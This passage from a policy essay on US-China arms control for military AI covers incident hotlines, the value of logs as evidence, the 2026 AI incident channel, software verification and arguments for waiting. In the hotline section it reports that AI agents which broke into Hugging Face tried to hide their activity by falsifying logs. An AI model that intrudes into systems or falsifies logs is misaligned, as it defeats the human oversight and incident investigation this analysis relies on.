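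States might agree to notify each other before deploying autonomous systems in disputed waters and to explain promptly when one malfunctions. Rivals would then be more likely to recognize an accident as an accident, and so less likely to expect an attack. Horowitz notes that outsiders can't tell how autonomous a vessel is, and that it's hard to convince a rival that a software failure was accidental. He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

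A hotline is much more useful when it carries evidence. Suppose China finds an AI agent from an American company inside an electricity network and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would always call an accident an accident, but would give the same explanation after 80% of deliberate attacks. Its denial then raises the chance of an accident from 50% to only about 56%. If Washington also handed over convincing logs, and could fake such logs after only 20% of deliberate attacks, the chance would rise to about 83%. However, the agents may tamper with that evidence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* repeats a Reuters report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

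The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. The two official texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the US text has "SI" where the Chinese text has "AI". Both promise a channel and further talks in or by November, but neither defines an incident. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of the channel as being established, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the next round of talks was due on 27 November. At the end of the month there was no clear public sign that the channel was working.

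Many of the unsettled questions are practical. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, raises similar points in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* and adds that the rules should set deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report.

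The channel has so far grown out of trade diplomacy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Officials from that process may be suited to discussing a company's runaway AI agents, but they are poorly placed to explain a drone swarm near Taiwan. The two armed forces are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication but had not signed it by mid-November, according to Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares*.

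A working hotline doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and Beijing declined. A government may also choose not to answer because it wants its rival to feel the danger, which is what Schelling recommended over Berlin.

### Why software is hard to verify

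Inspectors can check some nuclear limits by counting. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and compare what they found with declared numbers. A country can't build a missile submarine quickly, so the results of an inspection stay informative for a while.

The requirement that a person approve a strike may be a single software setting, which inspectors can't see by looking at the vehicle and which can be changed within minutes of their leaving. A state could register a cryptographic fingerprint of an approved version of the software, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. Inspectors could then check that a machine still runs that version without the state handing over the program. But the check covers only the machines that inspectors can reach, and it doesn't show how the program behaves.

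Letting inspectors examine a military AI program could reassure a rival, but it could also give the rival a working attack and so increase its gain from striking first. Admitting a known flaw before it is repaired is even worse. Horowitz adds that openness might help a competitor make its own AI more reliable. He would start by sharing safety techniques that don't improve military performance, like the coded locks that keep unauthorized people from arming nuclear weapons, but he concedes that nobody yet knows what the equivalent for AI would be.

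Physical arrangements may be easier to check than code. If a launch needs two people to close a switch that no computer can close, inspectors can check the switch and its wiring without examining the AI model. This could work for nuclear missiles, which are few and stay in service for decades, but it looks unworkable for thousands of cheap drones.

### The case for waiting

Some officials and analysts think formal limits are premature. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. The two governments have talked since, but Chris McGuire, the former arms-control official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. One argument for waiting is that nobody has settled which uses of AI are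 dangerous, so a treaty written now might ban something that turns out to prevent false alarms.

Mutual suspicion is another obstacle. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap. Americans, in turn, worry that China would sign an agreement and then cheat. An army that has a person check every target would be slower than an enemy that secretly doesn't. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council as saying that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. The United States is pressing ahead too, and Frudd reports that in September it announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

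The Biological Weapons Convention is a good example for the sceptics. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded a secret germ-weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to detect the violation. The United States had already given up such weapons and relied on its nuclear forces for deterrence, so the cheating was alarming but didn't leave the country defenceless.

The measures differ greatly in how much a state could gain by cheating. A state that secretly automated its nuclear retaliation would mostly endanger itself and everyone else, and would gain no advantage in battle. A state that secretly broke a promise not to enter nuclear command networks could start a war with a decisive advantage over a rival that had relaxed its defences. The rival can sign that promise more safely if it keeps looking for intruders and maintains forces that could survive an attack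 if the promise were broken. The sceptics have the better argument about limiting speed in conventional war, since cheating could give a state an advantage within hours and leave little trace. An incident channel requires much less trust from either side, because a government can still disbelieve a dishonest message.
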